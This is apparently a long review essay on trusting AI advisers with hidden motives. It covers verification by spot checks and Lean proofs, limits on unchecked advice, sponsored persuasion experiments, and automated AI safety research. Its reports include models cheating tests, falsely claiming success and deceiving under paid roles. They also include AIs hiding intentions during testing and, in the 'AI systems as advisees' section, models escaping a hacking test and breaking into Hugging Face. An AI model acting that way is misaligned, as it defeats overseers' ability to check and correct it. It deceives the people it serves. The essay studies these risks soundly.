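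Zhang and colleagues give an example of when several small checks can be better than one large one. A model gives an answer for the product of two 20-by-20 matrices (grids of numbers). Recomputing it would take 8,000 multiplications and 7,600 additions. The user can instead toss a coin for each column of the answer, add up the columns that came up heads, and compare the total with what the two original matrices give for the same columns. If a column contains an error, the totals can't match both when that column is included and when it is left out, so a wrong answer fails the check at least half the time.

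Five of these tests take 11,700 operations in all. With the reliability that Zhang and colleagues assume, they pass a wrong answer at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time. Repeating the multiplication could let through up to 6.2% of wrong answers, because a long calculation is easier to get wrong. But the reliability figures are only illustrative. If repeating the multiplication were half as taxing as Zhang and colleagues assume, it would catch about as many wrong answers as the five tests and reject fewer right ones.

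Random checks work poorly when a single fault can make the whole claim false. Suppose a model draws up a conference timetable that has to meet 100 requirements, and one of them fails because a speaker is due in two rooms at once. A randomly chosen check has a 1 in 100 chance of covering the failed requirement. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, he needs 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad timetable down to 5%, so it would be easier to go through the whole list once.

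The organiser can't safely save time by following up whatever looks odd in the model's answers, since a hostile model could use those answers to lead him away from the fault. Zhang and colleagues don't count follow-up questions towards the guarantee unless there is separate proof that they catch errors. If the organiser used four-fifths of his checks for follow-up questions, he would need 1,663 checks for the same guarantee.

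Questioning without a guarantee gave uneven results when one language model checked another. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to difficult science questions. Haiku accepted unchanged 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers and 15% of the wrong ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 25% of the correct ones and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer a sign that an answer was correct. When Sonnet was told to defend wrong answers to the science questions, Haiku accepted 6% to 9% of them. Zhang and colleagues did not test how reliably people carry out the checks their theory requires.

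### Proofs that a computer checks

A computer can check an adviser's argument if he writes it in a formal language. In Lean, one such language, a program confirms that every step of a mathematical proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a reader can rely on the result without following the proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. The manuscripts contained 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from a trial in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

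OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A sign error invalidated the main argument of one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or repairable. But he thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones, and he worried about the results without a Lean proof.

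Some of the manuscripts were hard even for specialists to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. The article's author also consulted ChatGPT, which dismissed at least one of the high-profile results as a serious hallucination. A reader who can't follow the proof can't tell which model is mistaken, but if the result has a Lean proof, he can find out by running a program.

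Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems that its model had failed to solve. The number of failures matters when people check proofs by reading them, but it doesn't affect the reliability of a proof checked in Lean. If 3,600 attempts had failed, for example, and human reviewers missed the errors in 1% of the faulty proofs, they would accept 36 false results.

Lean guarantees that the formal statement has been proved, but that statement may not mean what the reader thinks. Suppose an adviser claims to have proved Goldbach's conjecture, the famous unsolved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a definition elsewhere in his file makes "prime" mean any odd number, Lean will correctly accept his proof, but he has shown only that every even number above 2 is the sum of two odd numbers, which is obvious.

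Honest authors can make similar mistakes. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers (zero and the counting numbers), so a formula copied from a textbook may not mean what it meant there. A theorem may also rest on assumptions that contradict each other, which makes it true whatever it concludes. For example, any claim about all numbers that are both odd and even is true, because there are no such numbers.

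Lean lets an author skip a step in a proof by writing "sorry", but a reader can easily find these gaps by searching for that word. When OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean proofs contained no such gaps. A misleading definition is harder to spot, because the reader has to know both Lean and the subject.

Even so, formal proof leaves the reader much less to check. He has to understand the statement and its definitions, which may fill a page or two, but he can skip the argument, which may fill hundreds of pages. If he suspects the adviser of a hidden motive, he can have someone else write the formal statement before the adviser starts work. He must still judge whether the result is worth having. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist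 at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field. He thought only seven were notable, and just one had a Lean proof.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Researchers disagree about how much useful advice is, like mathematics, easier to check than to produce. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, wrote in 2022 that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every area of research and development. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, disputed the general claim later that year in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Both were interested in whether people could check safety research done by AI systems.

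The 200-digit number that Alice claimed was prime is a good example for Christiano. Its two factors are hard to find, but if an adviser supplies them, anyone with a computer can multiply them and confirm that the number is not prime.

Wentworth replies that people get their sense of how easy checking is from problems like this one, which computer scientists group together because their solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is that anyone who has learned a little programming can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Suppose an adviser hands over a program that tries the even numbers above 2 in turn and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody can say whether the program will ever stop until someone settles Goldbach's conjecture.

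A bridge can illustrate either side of the argument over whether checking work is easier than doing it. Its owner can test whether it bears a certain weight by parking loaded lorries on it, which is far easier than designing a bridge. But finding a flaw that the builder has hidden may be harder than building a sound bridge. Suppose the bridge has 10,000 welds and an inspector X-rays 100 of them at random. If a careless builder made 3% of the welds badly, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad weld. If a hostile builder spoiled only the one weld that will bring the bridge down in a storm, her chance of finding it is 1%. She would have to X-ray 9,500 welds to raise that chance to 95%, whereas an honest builder only has to make each weld properly.

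Experience of checking honest work is therefore a poor guide to how easily one could catch a liar. Most research and development, which Christiano had in mind, is done by people who want it to succeed.

Because the advisee chooses what to ask for, he can request only advice that he can check easily and conclusively, such as a pair of factors of a number or a formal proof, and ignore everything else. This makes a hostile adviser far less dangerous, but it rules out help with most medical, financial and political decisions.

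### Limiting what unchecked advice can do

Someone who can't check the advice can still limit how much of his decision depends on it. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses this choice for a person who asks an AI system which patients to treat, without knowing whether the system is honest or hostile.

Suppose a hospital knows that a risky treatment helps 40% of patients. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Without the AI, the hospital treats nobody, because treating everybody would be worth an average of −0.2 per patient.

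The hospital now gives the AI one more fact about each patient, such as whether he has a certain pattern of irregular heartbeats. This fact divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, but the hospital doesn't know how it relates to the treatment. The AI reports what share of each group the treatment would help, and the hospital treats any group where that share is at least half.

Suppose the treatment would help everyone in the smaller group and no one in the larger one. If the AI reports this honestly, the hospital treats only the smaller group, which is 40 of every 100 patients, and its average payoff is 0.4. A hostile AI can instead report that the treatment would help no one in the smaller group and two-thirds of the larger one. The hospital then treats the other 60 patients, none of whom benefit, and its average payoff is −0.6.

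The hospital can't expose this lie by comparing the report with its own statistics. It knows that the treatment helps 40 patients in 100, and the report implies the same total, since two-thirds of 60 is 40. The report is false only about which patients the treatment helps, and the hospital has no figures on that. Comparing advice with known facts would catch many honest errors, but a hostile adviser who knows the same facts can make his lie agree with them.

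The hospital can limit the damage by giving the AI a fact that picks out only a small group, say 10 patients in 100. At best, the treatment would help all ten, and the hospital gains 0.1 on average. At worst, a hostile AI gets all ten treated for nothing, and the hospital loses 0.1. The AI can't get the other 90 treated, because it would have to report that the treatment would help at least 45 of them, and the hospital would recognise the lie because it knows the treatment would help only 40 of the 100.

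This protection fails once the group reaches 20 patients in 100, because a hostile AI could then report that the treatment would help exactly half of the other 80. With a group of 25, the AI could report that all 40 patients who would benefit were among the other 75. The hospital would treat those 75, as many as 60 of them without benefit, and lose up to 0.45 per patient on average. It could gain at most 0.25 from an honest AI.

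How much the hospital should reveal depends on how likely the AI is to be hostile.

| Fact given to the AI | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the chance of a hostile AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that picks out 40% of patients | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| One that picks out just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

These thresholds assume that the fact is as useful as possible when the AI is honest and as harmful as possible when it is hostile. If the treatment helped fewer than a third of patients, the middle option would disappear. The hospital should then reveal the more informative fact if the AI was more likely to be honest than hostile, and reveal nothing otherwise.

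The hospital can do better if it knows roughly how much the new fact could matter. Suppose the treatment helps 30 patients in 100, and the hospital is sure that it helps at least 16% of any group the new fact could pick out. If the fact picks out a group of 16, an honest AI can still raise the hospital's result by up to 16 points per 100 patients. A hostile AI can lower it by only about 11, because the treatment will help two or three of the 16 anyway. Using the AI is therefore worthwhile even if it is as likely to be hostile as honest. But the hospital needs good evidence for the 16% figure, and it has not studied this fact before.

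Revealing only rare groups limits how many patients a hostile AI can harm, but not how badly it can harm each one. In Fudenberg and Liang's model, no single mistake causes a loss greater than 1, so a small group means a small loss. If one wrong treatment could start an epidemic, even a group of one patient could lead to a large loss. The protection also depends on the hospital having reliable statistics that the AI can't influence. The model covers a single decision, so it leaves out the possibility that a hostile AI gives good advice about small groups until the hospital trusts it with larger ones.

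*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) proposes a safeguard against that kind of patience. The user tests the AI on simulated tasks and keeps it from remembering earlier tasks or knowing whether the present one is real. This wouldn't be possible with a human adviser, who would remember the tests. If 99 tests and one real task come in random order, an AI that betrays the user at every opportunity has only a 1% chance of reaching the real task before a test exposes it. An AI that behaves well every time does no harm. Chen and colleagues find that with enough tests, the user can come as close as he likes to either exposing a hostile AI or making it behave.

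The method depends on the AI being unable to tell a test from a real task. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) points out that an AI that can tell them apart may hide its intentions during testing and act on them later. Chen and colleagues find that tests can still expose a hostile AI that has some clues about which tasks are real. But when the AI knows more than the user, a question's difficulty for the user is a clue that is hard to remove. The user can grade a test only if he can recognise a bad answer, and he most needs real advice on questions where he can't. An AI that can judge which questions are beyond the user could lie only about those and answer the rest honestly.

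## How people respond to AI advisers with hidden incentives

An AI adviser can mislead people without being hostile to them if someone who gains from their making a particular choice can influence what it tells them. The system may have no motives of its own, but that makes little difference to the people it advises, who still can't see whose interests the advice serves.

### Where the incentive comes from

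The system's owner has the most direct opportunity to influence its advice. A company that earns commissions can instruct its assistant to recommend the products that pay the most, and the user never sees the instruction. A company that makes its money from advertising also gains when people spend more time with the assistant. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) describe someone who tells a chatbot that he feels alone and has nobody to talk to. A system meant to help him might encourage him to seek out other people, while one meant to keep him talking might offer to be "the one place you come to". He may well find the second answer kinder.

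Outsiders can influence the advice too. A sponsor can pay the AI's owner, or a seller can write a product page to sway the AI assistants that read it. In the second case, even the owner may not know the advice is biased.

A model can also act on an incentive built into its assigned role. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) gave four fairly small language models roles that rewarded deception, but never told them to deceive. One role was an investment adviser on commission. The product that paid the adviser most had the lowest expected return and the highest volatility, so an investor had no reason to want it. Another was a guide who could see the whole maze and was paid for each instruction, which gave it a reason to send the explorer the long way round. All four models sometimes gave the self-serving advice. The experiment can't show how often they would do so, because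 Merrill and Srivastava deliberately collected equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers.

They also looked for the point in a model's written reasoning after which deception became much more likely. They kept the reasoning up to a given sentence, had the model finish it 50 times, and measured the share of deceptive endings. In 16% to 58% of the deceptive cases, depending on the model, that share rose by more than 30 percentage points at a single sentence, on average more than halfway through the reasoning. Human readers could often see the change, though a client who sees only the final recommendation could not. Most readers predicted deception in 26% of cases when the reasoning stopped just before that sentence, and in 79% when it included the sentence.

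Training can also create an incentive by rewarding a model for seeming right. Developers often have people judge a model's answers and then train it to produce more of what they approve. Suppose a model can find the right answer to 60 questions in 100, and the judges approve 80% of its right answers. Of its 40 wrong answers, they approve 20% if the mistakes are careless and 70% if the model presents them well. Training for approval will teach it to present them well. Its approval rate then rises from 56% to 76%, although it is still right only 60% of the time. The share of approved answers that are right falls from 86% to 63%.

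Wen and colleagues (2024) found this kind of effect in the language models of the time. Training on human approval made the models' wrong answers more convincing to people. This didn't require the models to intend to deceive, since the training rewarded mistakes that people missed. Newer models show a related habit called *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear. In an experiment described below, ChatGPT-5.5 did this far more than human advisers.

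### Advertising in ChatGPT

The incentives of AI advisers' owners became a practical question on 16 January 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that it would test advertisements in its chatbot. Under the principle of answer independence, one of several published with the plan and listed in PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users*, OpenAI promises that advertisements will not influence the answers, which should depend on what is most helpful to the user. Reports the previous month had suggested that the models might prioritize sponsored content, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*.

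The test began in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) repeated the company's promise about the answers. By the end of August, advertising was earning money at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). On 21 October, the company extended advertising to 89 countries, and its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* said that over 100,000 advertisers had used it. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reported that the company had also begun testing agents sponsored by businesses.

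An advertisement in a separate, labelled box is an open bias, because the user knows that somebody paid for it and what they want. If the payment shaped the answer itself, the motive would be hidden. The user can't tell from one answer whether OpenAI is keeping its promise that ads don't influence answers, since an honest recommendation of a sponsor's product would look the same as a paid one.

An outsider with more patience could look for a pattern. Suppose ChatGPT recommended a certain hotel chain in 20% of answers before the chain began advertising and in 30% afterwards. The outsider would need about 300 answers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, and would then have to rule out other explanations, such as a new version of the model or an improvement in the hotels.

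In January 2026, the University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* raised the question of whether voluntary safeguards would hold once advertising became central to OpenAI's business. The labels have already become less conspicuous. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* describes an early version with a shaded box and an unmissable "sponsored" at the top, and a recent one with no box and a small label off to the side. OpenAI told AdExchanger that users should be able to recognise an ad without guessing, and that it still keeps advertising separate from the answers. The change shows that OpenAI can revise the details of a safeguard within months, though it is not evidence that sponsors influence what ChatGPT recommends.

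### Covert promotion in a bookshop

The promise matters because sponsorship affects people's choices far more when it shapes what the assistant says. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose one book from a real Kindle catalogue. Some used a search engine, and others talked to a chatbot built on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

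| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

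The researchers asked participants which books the system had favoured. The detection score was the share of their answers that were correct, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

Listing the sponsored books first made little difference to how often people picked them, but people who talked to the persuasive chatbot picked them nearly three times as often as people who used the search engine. If 20% of the people who talked to that chatbot would have picked a sponsored book anyway, it redirected about half of the others. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they redirected people.

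The warning and labels reduced the chatbot's success by less than six points, a difference that could be due to chance. These participants knew about the bias but, as with the jar of coins, still had to work out how far to discount the advice. A chatbot can give good reasons for choosing a sponsored book, and the label doesn't show whether another book would have suited the reader better.

When the chatbot hid its persuasion, the sponsor's extra influence fell by about half, but only 15% of people said they had noticed any bias, compared with 22% when the chatbot did not try to hide it. The published scores imply that about 10% also reported bias when the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, so some of the 15% may have been suspicious by nature rather than especially observant.

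A chatbot's owner therefore has to weigh influence now against trust later, like the hostile adviser in Sobel's model. Suppose anyone who notices bias stops using the chatbot, and the chance of noticing is the same in every conversation. The blunter chatbot would keep a typical user for about 4.5 conversations and the subtler one for about 6.8. Not counting the sponsored books that people would have picked by chance, the blunter one would still sell more, about 1.8 per user compared with 1.4. On these figures, hiding the persuasion is more profitable only if a user is worth something to the owner apart from those sales, or if one user's discovery of the bias puts off others.

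After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let everyone choose again. In the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points.

Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbot had created real interest in the books, since most of the people who had kept one still wanted it after learning the truth. But about two-thirds of all participants had preferred a dollar to the book, so many of them had little reason to resist the chatbot. The researchers also picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average no worse than the rest. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can change which of several similar goods people choose when little depends on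 the choice. It doesn't show whether a chatbot could as easily sell people something they would regret.

### Advice on everyday problems

Shen and colleagues studied questions that matter more to people, about careers, money, privacy, health and relationships. They recruited 1,035 participants in the United States and Britain. Each participant picked a question someone might ask a chatbot, rated a related belief from 0 to 100, discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and rated the belief again. In some conversations, GPT-4o had no hidden aim. In the others, it had secret instructions to pursue one of five aims, in either a harmful or a benign version.

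| Subject of the hidden aim | Harmful version | Benign version |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Encourage emotional reliance on the AI | Encourage balanced use and support from other people |
| Work | Make overwork seem normal | Encourage rest |
| Privacy | Draw out sensitive details it doesn't need | Ask for little and leave the user in control |
| Spending | Steer towards purchases and sponsored options | Point out cheaper alternatives |
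| Opinions | Promote a preferred view of the world | Present several points of view |

AI advisers with hidden harmful aims shifted people's beliefs by about 10 points in the intended direction. Those with hidden benign aims had no detectable effect, and the average shift in conversations without a hidden aim was 1.4 points. Shen and colleagues conclude that manipulation is most dangerous when it serves harmful ends, but they also offer a simpler explanation, that people may already agree with the benign advice. Someone who rates the importance of rest at 95 out of 100 can move only five points higher, but an adviser who wants him to work through the night could lower his rating much further.

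A shift of 10 points is modest compared with the variation between people. Across all groups, ratings moved up or down by an average of about 16 points, so much of the movement had nothing to do with a hidden aim. The odds that a person would move towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the model promoted it.

Giving the model a profile of the participant made no significant difference. When the model had a harmful aim, the average shift was 10.4 points with details such as the person's age, personality and values, and 9.7 without them. Keeping such details from a chatbot may therefore give little protection against this kind of steering, although people also reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation.

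The researchers repeated the study with 115 people and a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ratings changed by almost exactly the same amount as before. But this comparison combines all the groups, including those without a hidden aim, so it doesn't establish that harmful aims worked equally well with the second model.

Shen and colleagues tried several existing automated methods for detecting manipulative language and found that none corresponded well with how far people's beliefs had moved. Four language models did better when asked to predict a participant's final rating from the conversation and the first rating. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts was between 0.38 and 0.46, so the predictions accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation. Such predictions could help an auditor find conversations worth examining, but they could also help a manipulative adviser judge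 whether its approach was working.

Shen and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025), people who talked to an assistant with a hidden harmful aim shifted towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. Giving the assistant explicit psychological tactics added little to this effect. Salvi and colleagues likewise did not need a special model, because ordinary ones followed an instruction to promote certain books.

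Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) compared how well a language model and paid human persuaders could talk people into true or false answers in a quiz. Robinson and colleagues cite this study among those that found language models typically at least as persuasive as humans. In a quiz, feedback can expose a bad adviser, as it did for participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but someone who asks whether to change career doesn't get such quick feedback.

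How long the effects last is uncertain. Shen and colleagues cite research in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but that AI was arguing against false beliefs. In their own study, they took the second rating straight after a single conversation, relied on what people said they believed, and avoided questions where bad advice could do serious damage. Repeated contact might strengthen the influence, or it might give people time to notice it.

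In all these experiments with people, the hidden aim came from the researchers' instructions. Merrill and Srivastava's models deceived without being told to, but they were still responding to a payment that the researchers had written into the role. The results are therefore most relevant to cases where an owner gives an assistant a secret commercial purpose. They don't show that any of these models would pursue a hidden aim of its own.

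### More trusted, but no more influential

People can trust one adviser more than another and still act the same way. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, about a quarter of whom acted as advisers.

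Participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by at least 0.9 standard deviations on each scale. But they donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Compared with no advice, the results are compatible with anything from the AI lowering donations by about £10 to raising them by about £1.

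This is a useful warning against treating a high rating for trust as proof of influence. It is much weaker evidence about hidden motives, because the AI had none. When advisers suggested a sum, the average was £36.70 from the AI and £35.90 from people, so there was little reason for the two groups to donate differently. (Only 64% of those with a human adviser believed that they were talking to a human, but the donation result was the same when the researchers left out the doubters.)

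The AI seems to have adapted its suggestions to the person it was talking to. When the researchers asked the model directly to make the decision, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, it endorsed the advisee's plan 87% of the time, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone.

Participants who found their adviser more sycophantic also tended to find it less manipulative, whether the adviser was an AI or a person. An adviser with a hidden motive might best exploit this by agreeing with people about most things and disagreeing only on the issue where it wanted to change their minds. Maier and colleagues did not test such an adviser.

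### AI systems as advisees

Someone who distrusts his own judgement might have an AI system weigh the advice for him, but that helps only if the system is harder to mislead than he is. Robinson and colleagues describe a failure in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One model had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" on their shared message board, with an invented six-minute deadline. The first model treated this as authorisation and ran code it had no permission to run.

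In experiments by Robinson and colleagues, hostile advice reduced the success rate of six models by 50 percentage points in the search for a safe download, 46 in online shopping and 26 in choosing a software repair. The researchers suspect that the models followed suggestions they could recognise as harmful partly because of training on human approval. A model that learns to satisfy requests may also learn to trust whoever makes them. The same training can also make a model's mistakes more persuasive.

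A warning in the instructions that the advice might be either helpful or manipulative raised the models' success under hostile advice by 18 points, though by less than one point in the software tasks. The warning also lowered their success by about 16 points when the advice was good, much as a warning about imposters harmed honest teams of chess-playing models.

Robinson and colleagues built a procedure to track an adviser's value that separates the advice from its persuasive wording. In one query, the model extracts the action the adviser recommends. In another, it rates that action from −1 to 1 without access to the adviser's message, and in a third, it chooses an action as if it had received no advice. The procedure uses the rating to update a level of trust in the adviser, then compares that level with an estimate of the model's own ability.

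The procedure raised success under hostile advice by 36 points, to about 67%. But Robinson and colleagues' averages suggest that it loses most of the benefit of good advice, although they say it largely keeps it. Good advice alone had raised success from 71% to 91%, and with the procedure success was only about 74%.

The formula helps to explain the loss. If trust starts at one half, a single suggestion with a positive rating of v raises it to

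1/2 + v²/4.

A model that can solve 70% of such tasks alone will switch to the adviser's choice only if v is above about 0.9. The average rating of helpful suggestions was 0.54. In the shopping and software tasks, which involved only one decision, even an honest adviser had little chance to earn enough trust.

The procedure protects a model mainly by making it act as though it had no adviser. On these averages, the procedure is the best choice only when between about 32% and 39% of advisers are hostile. With fewer hostile advisers, a model would do better to take advice in its usual way, and with more, to ignore advice altogether. This range is uncertain because the averages come from only 24 tasks. Lowering the estimate of the model's own ability would lead it to accept more good advice, but also more bad advice.

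## Relying on AI for advice about AI safety

A company that asks one AI system how to keep the next one safe is in much the same position as the weak chess player. The adviser may see further than the people it advises, and some researchers fear that its advice could end in disaster. Their argument has four premises:

- To make very capable AI systems safe, people will need help from systems more capable than themselves.
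- Some of those systems may have a motive to mislead them.
- People will often be unable to check the advice.
- A mistake may be impossible to undo.

If all four are true, reliance on AI advice could fail when it matters most.

### The case against reliance and the case for it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who suggested the chess experiment, made a stark version of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). The paper is about *alignment*, the task of giving an AI system aims that match those of the people it serves. Yudkowsky argued that people must succeed on the first critical try with a dangerously capable system, because failure would kill everyone. He also argued that no AI system could give them a plan that was both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough to check before acting on it.

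John Wentworth, who disputes that checking work is generally easier than producing it, thinks an adviser can mislead without lying. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he argued that a more likely route to disaster than deliberate deception is research that looks good, convinces developers that they have solved the problem, and is wrong.

Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get the first critical try right. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that they can learn something about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He also expects people to be able to recognise good research they couldn't have produced.

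The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the fullest case for cautious reliance in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He wants AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts, only faster. He argues that building such a system safely should be no harder than building a safe *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human. Anyone who thinks people could eventually build a safe superintelligence by themselves should therefore think they can safely build one of these research systems.

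Carlsmith would begin with research that people can check with experiments or mathematics. AI systems could do a great deal of it, including work on better ways to check other research. He thinks this has a real chance of working, but he expects it to fail if people can't evaluate the research, if the AI systems secretly work against them, or if developers don't give it enough time and money.

### How much help people need

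AI companies already rely on AI for some safety work. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, OpenAI and Anthropic were using language models before late 2025 to study how other models work, monitor their reasoning and spot attempted misuse. Anthropic has written that models able to automate much of AI research and development may be only a couple of years away, so it considers deliberate sabotage by its own models a threat worth addressing soon.

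Whether people need AI's help with safety depends partly on how fast they develop AI. Carlsmith worries that AI systems will speed up work on more capable AI while safety still depends on a few slow humans. A long pause would give those humans more time, but he doubts that developers will agree to one.

The premise is also stronger than the argument needs. An adviser can mislead people without being more capable than the best human experts, as long as it knows more than whoever checks its work. Carlsmith's plan would keep the gap between adviser and checker fairly small at first, because it uses systems about as capable as the best experts to help with the more capable systems that follow.

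### Cheating and false claims of success

Developers have found that their models sometimes mislead people in order to appear successful. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two such reports. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

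Cheating seems to be much rarer when a model can make honest progress. In an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 work as safety researchers and detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of the 39, the model only resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules. Another copy of the same model confirmed the cases, so the count would omit any cheating that the model couldn't or wouldn't recognise. Chen and colleagues add that their AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

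A model's claims of success are less reliable when the problems are harder. Suppose a model solves every problem within its ability and falsely claims success on 29% of the others. If 20 problems out of 100 are beyond it, about 7% of its claimed solutions are false. If 80 are beyond it, more than half are false, although the model is no more dishonest. Nobody knows how many of the open problems in AI safety are beyond current models.

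These results show that models will sometimes deceive people to get a good result. They don't show that any model has a lasting aim of its own that it hides from its developers. Bowkis and colleagues use the word *scheming* only for AI systems that covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective, not for isolated cheating. But ordinary tests could miss a scheming system that waits before acting on its objective.

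### Research with a score and research without one

Research by Claude Opus 4.8 has also included a notable success and a notable failure. The main difference between them was whether a test could measure the result.

Chen and colleagues chose ten known faults in AI models, including deception, sycophancy and following malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small model and tried them, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. A separate program scored the retrained model on three to five tests whose questions the copies never saw, and rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general abilities.

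The top-scoring method for each fault also improved the model's results on a further test hidden from the AI researchers. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for wider testing kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times larger. In one comparison, optimising for a single test did not produce a general improvement, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

The AI researchers also did better than people. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers, with up to eight hours each, contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results and the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

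In a smaller experiment closer to the situation that worries Yudkowsky, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best result scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This is encouraging evidence that a weaker system can help align a stronger one, but the gap in ability was small, and Sonnet had been optimising for the same kind of audit that measured its success.

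In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. It had six days for each, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and further funds for computing. The people who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission. They scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

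The AI had done all the engineering without help. But it tested its ideas on small datasets that it had picked by hand or made up, and presented weak negative results as real findings. It left more than half of its model budget unspent. A second attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same problems.

Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Newer models might also do better. But the graders had spent months on the same questions, and the worry for someone who relies on AI advice is that a less expert reader would have seen working code and a finished paper and might have missed the flaws.

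During the project, the AI sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later raised and never recommended acceptance. The AI mostly responded by adding caveats. The reviews did little to improve the research, but they could have protected a non-expert who read them.

Some of the most important safety questions have no objective measure. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can't release a possibly dangerous system just to see whether it does serious harm. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much they can infer from it about the system's behaviour after release. A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* contrasts this with work on making AI more capable, which people can ultimately judge by objective measures such as revenue. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to faults that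 tests can measure.

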